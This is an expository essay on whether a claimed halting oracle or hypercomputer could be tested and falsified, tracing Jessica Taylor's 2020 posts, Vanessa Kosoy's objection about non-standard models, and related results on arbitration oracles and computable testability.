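# Can hypercomputation be falsified? Jessica Taylor on testing a halting oracle

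## What a halting oracle is, and early doubts that one could be recognised

In two 2020 posts, Jessica Taylor asked whether an agent no more powerful than an ordinary computer could ever expose a false claim that a box solves the halting problem, which is to tell which computer programs eventually stop. Taylor first answered yes, provided that whenever the box reports that a program stops, it also gives a number of steps within which the program does so. After Vanessa Kosoy posted an objection beneath the piece, Taylor gave a more modest answer for boxes that can reply only yes or no. The strongest claim the agent could refute about such a box is the weaker one that it gives the right output for programs that stop, with any output allowed for the rest.

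### Turing machines, halting and oracles

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define what a person can calculate by following rules without insight. It has a tape of squares, each with one symbol on it, a head that reads and rewrites one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. Each instruction applies to one combination of the machine's state and the symbol under the head, and specifies which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. In the philosopher Toby Ord's *Hypercomputation*, the machine halts when no instruction applies, and its output is whatever is then on the tape. A Turing machine is in effect a computer program with unlimited time and, because its tape is endless, unlimited memory.

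The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out every calculation that a person could do by rote with pencil and paper. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), this is a thesis about human calculation, and Ord adds that Turing never denied that some physical device might compute more than a Turing machine can.

Because the table of instructions is a finite text, one machine can take another's table as its input and imitate it step by step. This solves half of the halting problem, since the imitation will eventually reveal any halt. But the imitation of a machine that never halts runs forever, and however long it has run, that alone doesn't show whether the machine will halt later.

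No program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program halts. Suppose a program H could do this, always stopping with the correct output. Then we could write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to check whether P halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs that P halts, and stops if H outputs that P doesn't. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs about it. This makes H wrong about D, so H cannot exist.

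A halting oracle is a function that correctly says, for every Turing machine, whether that machine ever stops. (The input can be part of the machine.) The function exists as a mathematical object, since each machine either stops or does not, but no program can compute it. Turing introduced the word "oracle" in 1939 and said about its nature only that "it cannot be a machine". The essay *Alan Turing* quotes this remark to support reading the oracle as a mathematical tool for asking what would become computable if certain answers were available.

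Hypercomputation means computing something that no Turing machine can compute. Most of the debate over it is about whether physics allows such a device. According to Nayebi (2012), in *Practical intractability*, the usual objections are either that the proposed designs need something infinite, such as unlimited precision, or that they leave unclear how anyone would use the relevant physics. Ord's definitions already bear on a separate question, whether anyone could recognise a hypercomputer. Ord calls a process "mathematically harnessable" only if its behaviour has a finite mathematical definition that science could come to know. He imagines a rod, made of a strange mineral, whose length is a non-computable number. Measuring the rod ever more finely would yield digits that no Turing machine can generate, but if science could learn nothing else about the length, the digits would be of no use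 to a mathematician.

### Refuting a claim and confirming it

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed that a scientific hypothesis must be falsifiable, meaning that an observation could show it to be false. The clearest cases have the form "for all n, p(n)", where p is a property that a program can check for any given number. One example is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For a given even number, a program can try all the pairs of smaller primes, and if every pair fails, the claim is refuted. No number of successes would prove the claim, since a later number might still fail, though a mathematical proof could settle it. A claim of the form "there is an n such that p(n)" can instead be proved by a single example but not refuted by any number of failures.

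A claim is falsifiable if, whenever it is false, some finite set of observations proves it false in a way that a program can check. Confirming a claim, in an equally strict sense, means proving it true from finitely many observations. Universal laws can be refuted but not confirmed. "Machine M never halts" is a universal law, because it means that for every n, M is still running after n steps.

### Machine Z and non-standard numbers

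Some machines run for ever, but we can't prove that they do from the usual axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, covering addition, multiplication and reasoning by induction. Suppose a program, machine Z, goes through every possible proof from those axioms in order of length and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. Z never halts if and only if PA is consistent, so proving that Z never halts amounts to proving that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Standard set theory does prove that PA is consistent, but if set theory is itself consistent, it cannot prove that the same kind of machine, built for its own axioms, never halts.

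If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, some machine must run forever without PA being able to prove that it does. Otherwise, a program could decide whether any machine M halts by alternately running M for another step and checking another candidate proof that M never halts, until M halts or a proof is found. No program can solve the halting problem, so such a machine must exist.

Since PA does not prove that Z never halts, adding the sentence "Z halts" to its axioms produces no contradiction (still supposing PA consistent). By another theorem of Gödel's, every consistent set of axioms of this kind has a model, that is, a structure in which all of them are true. So there is a structure in which every axiom of PA is true and Z halts after some "number" of steps, N. This N must be larger than every ordinary number, because for each ordinary number k one can prove in PA, by following the run,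 that Z is still going after k steps. Repeatedly subtracting 1 from N never reaches an ordinary number. Logicians call such a structure a non-standard model. A list of answers to halting questions drawn from this model would include "halts" for Z, and nothing provable in PA would contradict the list.

### Davis and the finite run of outputs

The logician Martin Davis raised the question of recognition in his 1958 textbook, *Computability and Unsolvability*. He asked how we could ever exclude the possibility that someone, perhaps a visitor from space, will one day present us with a device that "computes" a non-computable function. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007) take this passage as their starting point in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?* Davis later became the best-known critic of hypercomputation. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, report the complaint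 that its supporters get their results by dropping conditions of finiteness that are essential to Turing's analysis, but they also report that Davis conceded in 2004 that one cannot utterly exclude a physical realisation of something uncomputable.

In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation* (2006), Davis considers whether a hypercomputer could be recognised. He imagines the unveiling of the first one, whose engineers guarantee that it will print a non-computable infinite sequence of numbers. However long the audience watches, it will see only finitely many of them, and any finite sequence is the beginning of infinitely many computable sequences as well as infinitely many non-computable ones. A program that stored the numbers seen so far and then printed zeros forever would have produced the same output up to that point.

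This argument about confirmation is sound, but it also applies to refutation. Every finite run begins some non-computable sequence, so no output could refute the engineers' claim either. Observation can therefore neither confirm nor refute the bare claim that a sequence is non-computable. That claim is also not very interesting. As Leshem (2018) remarks in *An experimental uncertainty implied by failure of the physical Church-Turing thesis*, a random number generator almost surely produces a non-computable sequence, and a useless one. A box that computes a particular non-computable function, such as the halting function, would be worth having, and a single wrong answer would refute the claim that a box does this.

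In 2004, Davis wrote on a mailing list for the foundations of mathematics that confirming an alleged hypercomputer to be one would be "fraught with difficulty". The philosopher Neil Tennant thought this an understatement. In the exchange, quoted in *Davis's reply to Ord re hypercomputation* (Jones, 2004), Tennant suggests that if nobody could know a device to be a hypercomputer, there is no fact of the matter about whether it is one. That seems too quick. If "know" means "prove from finitely many observations", the same reasoning would imply that there is no fact of the matter about whether any unrestricted law of nature is true.

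### The reply from ordinary computers

The standard reply to Davis is that the argument proves too much. Chow (2004), in *The Myth of Hypercomputation*, likes the argument but worries that it also shows that nobody can know an ordinary computer is multiplying. A person can check only finitely many products, and those results also fit any number of other functions, some of them non-computable, that agree with multiplication so far and differ later. A similar reply applies to the objection that a hypercomputer must accept inputs too long for the universe to hold. A Turing machine must accept them too, as Chow pointed out in a message that Taranovsky (2004) quotes in *Re: On Hypercomputation*.

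Leitsch and colleagues see a difference between a digital computer and a device of unknown origin. Anyone can learn how a digital computer works, read its program, and in principle prove from the program what it will do on every input. The unknown device has no program we can read. They are right about programs, but a proof about a program doesn't show that the hardware follows it. To check that, we still need finite tests and some trust in physics, and physics might give us reason to trust a hypercomputer too. Ord (2004), in *Re: The Myth of Hypercomputation*, asks whether we would really refuse the answers of a halting machine if the best classical computers had checked them for a thousand years without finding an error, and if settled physical theory explained how it worked.

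So the reply succeeds against Davis on confirmation, but refuting a halting oracle is different from refuting a multiplier, and Kosoy too holds that ordinary computers differ in principle. If a supposed multiplier gets a product wrong, anyone can show the error by working out the product, but there may be no way to show that a supposed halting oracle got a machine wrong. Chow gives an example like machine Z, but with far stronger axioms. The box receives a program that searches for a contradiction in set theory plus some enormous infinite cardinal, and prints that the program will not halt. Chow leaves open whether this should raise one's confidence in the axioms, one's prior confidence in the axioms should count in favour of the box, or neither. If the box had printed "halts" and the axioms were consistent, no amount of running the program would have exposed the mistake.

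### What a test set can do

Leitsch and colleagues come closest to the question that Taylor later asked, since they want to know how one could "falsify, or even verify" a claim of hypercomputation. They treat the device as a black box: something that accepts any input from a given set and always returns an output after some time, with nothing known about its insides. If no Turing machine computes the relation between inputs and outputs, they call the box a strong hypercomputer. (A weak one computes something computable, but faster than any Turing machine could.)

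Leitsch and colleagues propose testing the box on a finite list of problems, some with the answer yes and some no, that people have already solved and preferably proved. One wrong answer refutes the claim, unless the box is a random device that is allowed to err, but answering every problem correctly proves nothing about the infinitely many problems not on the list. They allow that a perfect score would be suggestive if the box also took no longer on problems with long proofs than on problems with short ones, since a program that searches for proofs would slow down.

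The examiners can refute the box's answers only on problems they have solved themselves. An examiner who accepted only proofs from PA could never put Z on the list, and one who accepted proofs from set theory could include Z but not set theory's own counterpart to Z.

Leitsch and colleagues show why we cannot count on the box to supply proofs of its answers. Let X be a set for which a program can confirm membership by finding a proof, but no program can decide membership in every case. The set of machines that halt is an example. Suppose there were a computable function g such that every member x of length n had a proof no longer than g(n). Because the alphabet is finite, only finitely many derivations fit within that bound. A program could calculate the bound, write out all those derivations and check whether any of them ends in x. This would decide whether x belongs to X, which no program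 can do in every case, so no such g can exist. For a machine that halts, the natural proof is a record of its run, which may be longer than any computable function of the machine's size predicts. Machines that never halt are a harder case, because no sound proof system with mechanical rules can prove non-halting for all of them.

Questioning a box can sometimes verify more than a written proof can. Leitsch and colleagues describe a box that reports that no relabelling of the points would turn one network into another. The examiner secretly picks one of the two networks at random, shuffles its labels and asks the box which it is. If the report was false, the shuffled network could have come from either, so the box can only guess, and its chance of surviving N rounds is 1 in 2<sup>N</sup>. This kind of questioning works for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory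 (the class PSPACE). Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, had speculated that verification reaches its limit at the NP-complete problems, the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check, but an examiner who can toss coins can apparently go further. However, every problem in PSPACE is computable, so this result does not cover the halting problem.

Leshem's theorem removes a more patient hope. Let a box emit bits one at a time, and let the claim be that they are the bits of one particular non-computable sequence Ω, for instance the correct halting answers for all machines in a numbered order. After each bit a testing program may say "accept" or "reject", and it may change its mind. Leshem requires only that it settle in the end, on "accept" if the sequence is Ω and on "reject" if it is anything else. No program can do this. Suppose one did. On Ω itself it accepts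 at every stage from some stage m onwards. Consider the finite strings of bits on which it would likewise accept at every stage from m on. If infinitely many of these began with a given wrong opening, there would be an infinite sequence with that opening on which the program accepted for ever, and there is none. So each wrong opening dies out. To calculate the nth bit of Ω, list the surviving strings of greater and greater length until all of them agree on that bit. Since Ω always survives, the bit they agree on is correct, and Ω would be computable after all. (Leshem's own version counts every string that the program accepts at its last bit, for which the step to an infinite sequence does not follow; counting only the strings accepted throughout repairs it.)

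If the claim about Ω were falsifiable, "accept until refuted" would be a testing program of this kind. So no claim that specifies every bit of a non-computable output is falsifiable. The proof needs the output to come in bits so that there are finitely many strings of each length to list.

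## Taylor's first post of 2020: an oracle that must state the halting time

In the first post, Taylor asks whether hypercomputation is a meaningful hypothesis. We can define a halting oracle in the language of Peano arithmetic, but Taylor points out that a definition may not be enough. The continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, is also easy to write down, but the standard axioms neither prove nor refute it, and some mathematicians think it has no truth value. Taylor therefore uses Popper's criterion and asks whether observation could refute the claim that a given box is a halting oracle.

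### The two possible errors

Taylor treats the box as a function O that takes the description of a machine and returns "halts" or "never halts". If O returns "never halts" for a machine that does halt, anyone can expose the error by running the machine until it stops, and the step count is a proof that others can check. If O returns "halts" for a machine that runs forever, running it will never reveal the error, and a general method of proving such errors would solve the halting problem. Taylor concludes that the plain claim "O is a halting oracle" is not falsifiable.

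This reasoning considers each answer separately, so it doesn't show whether a false "halts" would always contradict some of the box's other answers. Leshem's theorem shows that it need not, because the claim specifies every bit of a non-computable output, and no such claim is falsifiable.

Taylor then defines a stronger oracle, the constructive halting oracle. It returns "never halts" for every machine that never halts, and for a machine that does halt, it returns a number n such that the machine stops within n steps (n may be larger than necessary). The name comes from constructive mathematics, in which a proof that a number exists must supply the number. If the box returns n for a machine M, we can run M for n steps, and if M is still going, the box is wrong. We can expose a false "never halts" as before. Every box that doesn't meet the definition makes at least one of these errors, so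 the claim "O is a constructive halting oracle" is falsifiable.

A box that meets the definition also solves the halting problem, since we can read any number it gives as "halts". No program can solve the halting problem, so the claim that a box meets the definition is a falsifiable claim of hypercomputation.

The checks are finite but could be very long. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) discusses the Busy Beaver function BB(k), the most steps a halting machine with k states and two symbols can take from a blank tape. BB(4) is 107, and BB(6) is more than 7.4 × 10<sup>36,534</sup>. BB grows faster than any computable function, and a constructive halting oracle would have to state halting times that grow as fast. Taylor's argument is explicitly about an idealised tester with as much time as the check needs.

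### Harder questions as a game

The statement "M halts" uses only one "there is", since it means that there is a step at which M stops. Harder statements alternate "there is" with "for every", and a halting oracle can't decide all of them. In an appendix, Taylor extends the definition to any finite number of alternations. The box must answer "true" or "false" and supply a witness, which is a rule for choosing each "there is" value from the values before it. If the answer is "false", the witness is for the statement's negation, which swaps "there is" and "for every".

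A commenter recognised this as game semantics, which treats a logical statement as a game between two players. The Verifier chooses the values for "there is", the Falsifier chooses those for "for every", and the statement is true if the Verifier has a winning strategy. On this reading, the box picks a side and the user plays the other.

The statement "M halts on only finitely many inputs", where the inputs are natural numbers, means that there is a bound b such that, for every input c above b and every number t, M is still running on c after t steps. If the box answers "true", it must supply b. The negation is that, for every b, M halts on some input c above b within some number t of steps. If the box answers "false", it must supply a rule that turns any b into a suitable c and t.

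Suppose the box answers "true" with a bound b, but M halts on some input above b. The challenger runs M on all the inputs above b, interleaving their steps, until one run halts. That input and its step count refute the box. This works whether M halts on infinitely many inputs, which makes "true" wrong, or on finitely many, which makes only the bound wrong. For example, if M halts on n exactly when n and n + 2 are both prime, the input 1019 refutes a bound of 1000.

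Now suppose the box answers "false". The challenger submits the bounds 0, 1, 2, ... in turn. For each c and t that the box returns, the challenger runs M on c for t steps. If M halts on only finitely many inputs, the challenger will eventually submit a bound that none of them exceeds. No correct reply to that bound exists, so the box's reply must fail the check. If M halts on infinitely many inputs but the box's rule is faulty for some b, the challenger will eventually reach that b too.

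With more alternations the game has more turns, but the argument is the same. If the box took the wrong side, the opposite statement is true, so the challenger has a good move at every turn whatever the box replies. If the box took the right side but gave a faulty witness, some sequence of moves leads to a false result. Every play is a finite list of numbers, so the challenger can find a winning one by having a program try them all in order until the box loses. Taylor assumes that the box's choice at each turn doesn't depend on moves the challenger hasn't made yet.

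### What Taylor concluded

Taylor concludes that an empiricist who accepts falsifiable statements as meaningful must also accept as meaningful the statement that a certain box is a constructive halting oracle. On that view, hypercomputation is a viable hypothesis that we should not dismiss in advance as meaningless, "even if it is not likely given other evidence about physics, anthropics, etc."

Taylor still thought physical hypercomputation unlikely five years later. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications* (jessicata, 2025), Taylor argues that a digital computer could be conscious, partly because physics would have to contain hypercomputation, "which is dubious", if no digital computer could reproduce a mind's behaviour. This is consistent with the 2020 post, since a hypothesis can be meaningful but improbable.

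### Kosoy's objection

Kosoy objected that a constructive halting oracle has to deliver an arbitrary natural number, while a realistic observer can take in only finitely many bits per unit of time. The box would have to print the number digit by digit, and the user would not know how many digits to expect.

Machine Z halts if it finds a contradiction in PA, and in some non-standard model of PA it halts after N steps. A box could give the answers that are true in that model. If a machine really halts, the box prints the right number of steps, because the model contains the same finite run. If PA proves that a machine never halts, the box prints "never halts", because everything provable in PA is true in the model. For Z, however, the box prints "halts" and starts on the digits of N, which never end because N is larger than every ordinary number. After a thousand digits, the user knows only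 that the number is long, and running Z alongside the box shows only that Z hasn't halted yet.

A cruder box might print "halts" for Z followed by an endless string of random digits, but the user might expose it by asking about related machines. Suppose one machine runs Z and halts only if Z halts after an even number of steps, and another does the same for odd numbers. A box that printed "halts" for Z and "never halts" for both of these would contradict itself, and PA could prove it. In the model, N is either even or odd, so a box that follows the model passes this test and every other consistency test that PA can supply. Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, illustrates this with an imaginary interrogation about X, the number that supposedly encodes a contradiction in PA. The questioner asks whether X is greater than 10<sup>500,000</sup> and is told yes, then asks what X + 1 is and is told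 Y. The questions can go on forever without producing a contradiction or identifying X as an ordinary number.

Having the box output the number of digits first doesn't help. If N had an ordinary number L of digits, it would be less than 10<sup>L</sup> and therefore ordinary too. So the length of N is also larger than every ordinary number, and the box would never finish outputting it. The same goes for the length of the length. No code with a finite alphabet avoids the problem, because if every number has a finite code whose end the reader can recognise, there is also an endless string that looks at every point like the start of some number's code.

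The user also can't set a deadline by computing a limit on the number of digits. Such a limit would give a computable limit on how long halting machines run, and none exists. A genuine oracle would therefore miss any such deadline for some machines.

Kosoy claims only that the user can't expose the box "without assuming axioms beyond PA". A user who accepts set theory can expose this box, but not one that follows a suitable model of set theory and falsely answers "halts" for set theory's counterpart to Z. Yedidia and Aaronson have written out a 7,910-state machine that could serve as the test case.

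Taylor replied that the point was "really important" and added a note at the top of the post explaining that it is about a setting in which the oracle "may be assumed to return a standard natural". The argument is valid on that assumption. For an observer who reads digits, though, this means assuming that the printing will stop. If that is false, no finite observation will refute it, which is the same difficulty that arose with "Z halts".

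### The 2018 exchange

Kosoy had already described such counterfeit oracles in an online discussion in 2018. Another participant had imagined a device that runs any Turing machine at an accelerating rate, taking half a second for the first step, a quarter for the second and so on, so that even an endless run finishes within a second. If the simulated machine hasn't halted by then, the device resets itself "in a poof of pixie dust". The participant thought it would be reasonable to believe in the device if the cleverest scientists could find no test that it failed. Besides collecting yes/no answers, the scientists could respond to a report that M halts by having the device run a program that counts M's steps and outputs the total, which they could then check on an ordinary computer.

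Kosoy answered that an oracle from a non-standard model would pass these tests. The halting time it stated would be too large for any finite memory, but users could inspect any of its digits, and if they asked whether it was greater than some known number, the answer would always be yes.

The participant gave the good reply that the counterfeit would itself be a hypercomputer. If a program could produce the counterfeit's yes/no answers, we could use it to build the contrary program D from the proof about the halting problem. If the answer for D is "never halts", D halts. If the answer is "halts", D loops forever, and PA can prove that it does. Either answer would be wrong, but the counterfeit is never wrong about machines that halt or machines that PA can prove loop forever. So no program can produce the answers, and a sceptic who wants to avoid hypercomputers can't appeal to this counterfeit.

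The participant suggested that sceptics should instead suspect a box that falsely reports some halting machines as non-halting, but only when the proof that they halt is too long for anyone to have found yet. Anyone who waited long enough would eventually expose such a box. The participant thought that after a long enough run of successes, continuing to predict its exposure would start to resemble a God-of-the-gaps argument. Kosoy conceded that we could become confident, extremely slowly, that a device was some kind of hypercomputer, but held that we could never find out which kind.

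### Why the number of possible outcomes matters

The objection rests on a general theorem about complete hypotheses, those that fix every future observation. In the 2020 comment, Kosoy says that if a computable procedure can test a complete hypothesis "asymptotically", the hypothesis must describe a computable environment. The 2018 version is about degrees of belief. Let h be a non-computable function, and let f be the function that the box computes. Then no sequence of computable tests will give us a credence in "f = h" that tends to 1 if the statement is true and to 0 if it is false. If h is computable, we can get such a credence by computing h(0), h(1), h(2) and so on, and comparing them with the box's outputs. We move our credence closer to 1 with each match and drop it to 0 at the first mismatch.

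Kosoy says one can turn this into a theorem but doesn't give the proof. Kelly and Schulte (1995), in *The Computable Testability of Theories Making Uncomputable Predictions*, had already proved a result that covers it. They consider a program that reads an endless stream of observations and keeps issuing verdicts on a hypothesis. The program verifies the hypothesis in the limit if it eventually settles on "true" exactly when the hypothesis is true. It doesn't have to be able to detect that it has settled.

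Kelly and Schulte show that if a program can verify a complete hypothesis in this sense, and each observation has only finitely many possible outcomes, a program can compute all of the hypothesis's predictions. They eliminate wrong openings as in the proof of Leshem's theorem above. To apply the result to credences, they read any credence above one half as "true" and any other as "false", so a credence that tends to 1 or 0 gives a verdict that eventually stops changing.

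This result does not carry over to observations with infinitely many possible outcomes. Kelly and Schulte construct a complete hypothesis that a program can refute with certainty whenever it is false, although its predictions are not even definable in arithmetic. This is much worse than being non-computable, since a formula of arithmetic can define the halting function. Their construction starts from a non-computable sequence of bits and attaches to each bit a number that helps a program to check the sequence. Taylor's first post does much the same when it attaches a step count to "halts". (To make Taylor's hypothesis complete we would have to demand the exact step count, which is just as easy to check.)

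A program can test predictions it cannot compute. Kelly and Schulte present this as a correction to the simple picture in which a scientist derives each prediction and compares it with the data. Someone testing a constructive halting oracle runs M and waits, without first working out what the box should print for M. A false "never halts" may go unrefuted for a very long time before M stops.

Machine Z shows why the number of outcomes matters. If each answer arrives whole, the possible false answers for Z are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a run of n steps refutes the answer n. We can refute any false answer by running Z long enough, but we can never finish refuting them all, so we never learn from the tests that Z runs forever. The claim can therefore be falsifiable without giving us a way to compute the answers.

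If the answers arrive in digits, there are only finitely many possible outputs of each length. Suppose a program could still refute every false output eventually, and that the first machine we ask the box about, M, never halts. As in Leshem's proof, the program would by some stage have refuted every output that opens with the wrong answer, "halts". We could wait for that stage to confirm that M never halts. Since we can also recognise machines that do halt by running them, we would have solved the halting problem, which is impossible. So some false outputs must escape refutation, however the box writes its numbers, and the endless digits of N are an example.

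### What an observer can still have

Kelly and Schulte also consider the claim Taylor began with, which concerns the exact halting function with yes/no answers. They show that a program can refute but not verify this claim in the limit. A program refutes a claim in the limit if it settles on "false" if and only if the claim is false.

One such program runs, one at a time, the machines for which the box has printed "halts", waiting for each to stop. It shows "false" while it waits, and "true" for a moment each time one stops. In the background it runs the machines for which the box has printed "never halts", and if any of those stops, it shows "false" from then on. If the box is a genuine halting oracle, every wait ends and "true" keeps coming back. But the program never finishes running Z if the box wrongly prints "halts" for it, so it shows "false" forever.

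If the box is a fake, the observer will eventually settle on the right verdict but may never know that it is final, because the observer can't rule out from the run that Z halts after an enormous number of steps. If the box is genuine, the verdict alternates forever, and no other program could be guaranteed to settle on "true" for a genuine box without also settling on "true" for some fake.

These limits apply to the complete hypothesis that the box gives the correct answer for every machine. Kosoy notes that a computable procedure can test some incomplete hypotheses that involve hypercomputation, such as "this box is a halting oracle in some model of PA". A program can test this by searching for a proof in PA that the box's answers so far can't all be true. If the hypothesis is false, such a proof exists and the program will find it. If the hypothesis is true and PA is consistent, the box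 is a hypercomputer, though it may still be wrong about Z.

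## Taylor's second post of 2020: oracles that answer only yes or no

In the second post, Taylor accepts Kosoy's objection and considers only boxes that answer each question with a single bit, 0 or 1, so no answer can run on forever like the digits of N. The claim about the box can also include a deadline, such as a minute per question, because a single bit takes the same time to print for every machine. A box that misses the deadline has also failed.

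Leshem's theorem still excludes the plain halting claim, which specifies every bit of a non-computable output. Taylor avoids this by specifying only some of the bits.

### The arbitration oracle

A binary Turing machine is one that outputs 0 or 1 if it halts. An arbitration oracle takes the description of such a machine and always returns a bit. If the machine halts, the oracle must return the machine's output. If the machine never halts, the oracle may return either bit.

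The claim that a box is an arbitration oracle is falsifiable. If it is false, some machine halts with one bit but the box returns the other, and running that machine until it halts reveals the error, as it does for a false "never halts". Machines that never halt can't make the claim false, because no answer about them counts as wrong.

No program can be an arbitration oracle. Suppose a program O were one. We could write a machine N that reads its own code (a standard construction allows this), runs O on it and outputs 1 − O(N). O always stops, so N does too. O must then return the bit that N outputs, which is impossible because N outputs the opposite bit.

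N can run O inside itself only because O is a program. If machines could consult the same oracle that we ask about them, N would defeat every arbitration oracle, computable or not. Taylor took the idea for the definition from reflective oracles, which answer questions about machines that consult them and avoid the contradiction by answering some questions at random. A reflective oracle asked about N can return 0 or 1 with equal probability. N's output is then equally likely to be 0 or 1, so neither answer is wrong.

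A commenter told Taylor that Scott Aaronson had already described the same task in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, where he called it the "consistent guessing problem". Aaronson had asked students on a midterm exam to prove that no program can solve it, and at least half of them did.

### What the definition gives up

For any machine M, let M₁ be the machine that runs M and outputs 1 if M halts. If an arbitration oracle returns 0 for M₁, then M never halts, because otherwise the oracle would have to return 1. If it returns 1, M may halt or run forever. If PA is consistent, Z₁ never halts, so the oracle may return either bit for it. Switching to a machine M₀ that outputs 0 when M halts doesn't help, because the oracle may return 0 whether or not M halts.

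Some arbitration oracles do solve the halting problem. A commenter on Aaronson's post imagined a traveller who meets three of them at a crossroads. For machines that never halt, one always returns 1, another always returns 0, and the third may return either. The traveller can query all three about M₁ to find out whether M halts, without knowing which oracle is which. If M halts, all three must return 1, and if it doesn't, at least one returns 0. But the claim that a box is an arbitration oracle doesn't imply that it follows a fixed rule for machines that never halt.

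### The ceiling argument

Taylor argues next that arbitration is the most that a tester who relies on PA can refute about a yes/no box.

If PA is consistent, an arbitration oracle can settle every sentence of PA without contradiction. The procedure takes the sentences in order. For the first one, S, it builds a machine that searches for proofs in PA. The machine outputs 1 if it finds a proof of S, outputs 0 if it finds a proof of "not S", and never halts if PA proves neither. The procedure then queries the oracle about this machine, and adds S to the axioms if the oracle returns 1, or "not S" if it returns 0. It repeats this for each later sentence, using the enlarged axioms. No step can introduce a contradiction, because the oracle has to return 1 if the axioms already prove S, and 0 if they prove "not S". If they prove neither, we can safely add either.

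For any property P of boxes that we can define in the language of PA, such as being a halting oracle, we can add to PA a symbol for the box's answers and an axiom that those answers have property P. If this theory is consistent, the same procedure settles all its sentences too, including ones such as "the box returns 1 for question 17". A machine with an arbitration oracle can therefore imitate a box with property P. When asked a question, it works through the list until it reaches the sentence about that question, then returns the answer it has settled on.

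The imitation's answers are all consistent with PA and with P, so no set of them can be used to prove in PA that the box lacks P. But if P requires more than an arbitration oracle can compute, the box does lack it. Kosoy's counterfeit halting oracle is an imitation of this kind, and Taylor's argument shows that one can be built using only an arbitration oracle.

### The same ceiling without PA

Results in computability theory confirm the ceiling and remove its dependence on PA. If we number the questions, a box's answers form an infinite sequence of bits, and a claim about the box is true of some sequences and false of others. The claim is falsifiable if a program can list finite openings such that a sequence begins with a listed opening exactly when the claim is false of that sequence. Logicians call the set of sequences of which the claim is true a Π⁰₁ class. *Milliken's tree theorem and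 its applications* (2020) stresses that, by definition, a program can generate the complement of such a class.

We can use an arbitration oracle to compute a member of any such class that isn't empty. We build the sequence one bit at a time. Suppose the opening σ chosen so far begins some sequence in the class. The next opening is either σ0 or σ1. Consider a machine that reads the program's list and outputs 1 if it finds that the list excludes everything beginning with σ0, or 0 if it finds this for σ1. If nothing in the class begins with σ0, finitely many listed openings are enough to exclude all its continuations, so the machine eventually outputs 1 and the oracle must return 1. Similarly, if nothing in the class begins with σ1, the oracle must return 0. If both openings are still possible, the machine never halts and either bit will do. So we can always append the oracle's answer to σ.

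So if any box could satisfy a falsifiable claim, a box built from an arbitration oracle satisfies it too. This result is stronger than Taylor's because it covers every computable way of refuting a claim, including those that use axioms beyond PA. The logician Dana Scott proved the corresponding fact about complete extensions of PA in the 1960s.

A complete extension of PA is a consistent set of sentences that includes the axioms of PA and, for every sentence, either that sentence or its negation. Soare (2016), in *Peano Arithmetic and Π⁰₁-Classes*, says that an oracle has PA degree if it can compute a complete extension. Taylor's procedure shows that arbitration oracles can compute one, and Aaronson's post shows the converse, that a complete extension can be used to arbitrate. To arbitrate on M, we search the extension for either "M outputs 1" or its negation. We will find one of them, and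 if M halts, it will be the true one, because PA can prove what a halting machine outputs. A theorem of Gödel and Rosser shows that no complete extension is computable, and Aaronson wanted to derive that theorem from the unsolvability of consistent guessing.

### Weaker than a halting oracle

A halting oracle can easily arbitrate. We ask it whether M halts, then run M to get its output bit if it does and return 0 if it doesn't. In the comments on the post, Aaronson wondered whether the converse holds. Andy D (Andrew Drucker) sketched a proof that it doesn't, found a gap in it, and then realised that the result follows from a known theorem. Another commenter traced that theorem to a 1972 paper by Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare.

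Taylor gave a different proof in 2024, in *The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem*. If a single program could turn any arbitration oracle into a halting oracle, we could rewrite every machine that uses a halting oracle so that it uses an arbitration oracle instead. The rewritten machine would halt with every arbitration oracle if the original halts, and with none otherwise.

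An ordinary program can recognise machines that halt with every arbitration oracle. It simulates the machine and splits the simulation in two at each new question, with one branch for each possible answer. Alongside this, it runs the machines that the questions are about, and drops a branch if one of them halts with the other bit. If the simulated machine halts with every arbitration oracle, there comes a time when all the remaining branches have halted. (Taylor writes the branches as axioms of propositional logic and searches for a proof that the machine halts.)

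A halting oracle could then determine whether a machine with a halting oracle halts, because the conversion would turn that into a question about an ordinary program. But the contrary program D from the proof about the halting problem can also be constructed when programs may consult a halting oracle. No program with a halting oracle can therefore decide which programs with a halting oracle halt, so the conversion cannot exist.

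Jockusch and Soare's theorem gives a stronger conclusion. *The reverse mathematics of Ramsey-type theorems* (2016) says that, "surprisingly", being able to compute a complete extension of PA is no help in computing any given non-computable set X. More exactly, for each non-computable X there is an arbitration oracle from which no program can compute X. This limits how useful the strongest falsifiable claim is to a user. A genuine arbitration oracle does something that no program can do, but the claim doesn't guarantee that the oracle will compute any particular non-computable function.

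### When the tester also has an oracle

Taylor also argues that giving the tester a genuine arbitration oracle makes no further claims falsifiable. Suppose that, with the help of any arbitration oracle, the tester could refute every false claim that a box has property P. The oracle and the box can be treated as one larger box, with the joint claim that the oracle part arbitrates correctly and the other part has P. A tester without help could refute this claim whenever it is false, by looking for a mistake in the oracle part while using that part's answers to test the other. By the ceiling argument, a machine with a single arbitration oracle could then supply both parts, so P requires no more than arbitration.

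A commenter noticed that in this argument one hidden machine controls both the tester's oracle and the box, and can coordinate their answers. In a real test, the tester's oracle might be independent of whatever controls the box. Taylor replied that it seemed hard for two arbitration oracles to be more helpful than one, "but I'm not sure exactly how to prove this".

The commenter was right that independence can matter. Suppose the box returns "halts" for Z and the tester's oracle returns 0 for Z₁. If Z halted, the oracle would have to return 1, so the tester knows the box's answer is false. An arbitration oracle that returns 0 for every machine that never halts would expose all false reports of halting in this way.

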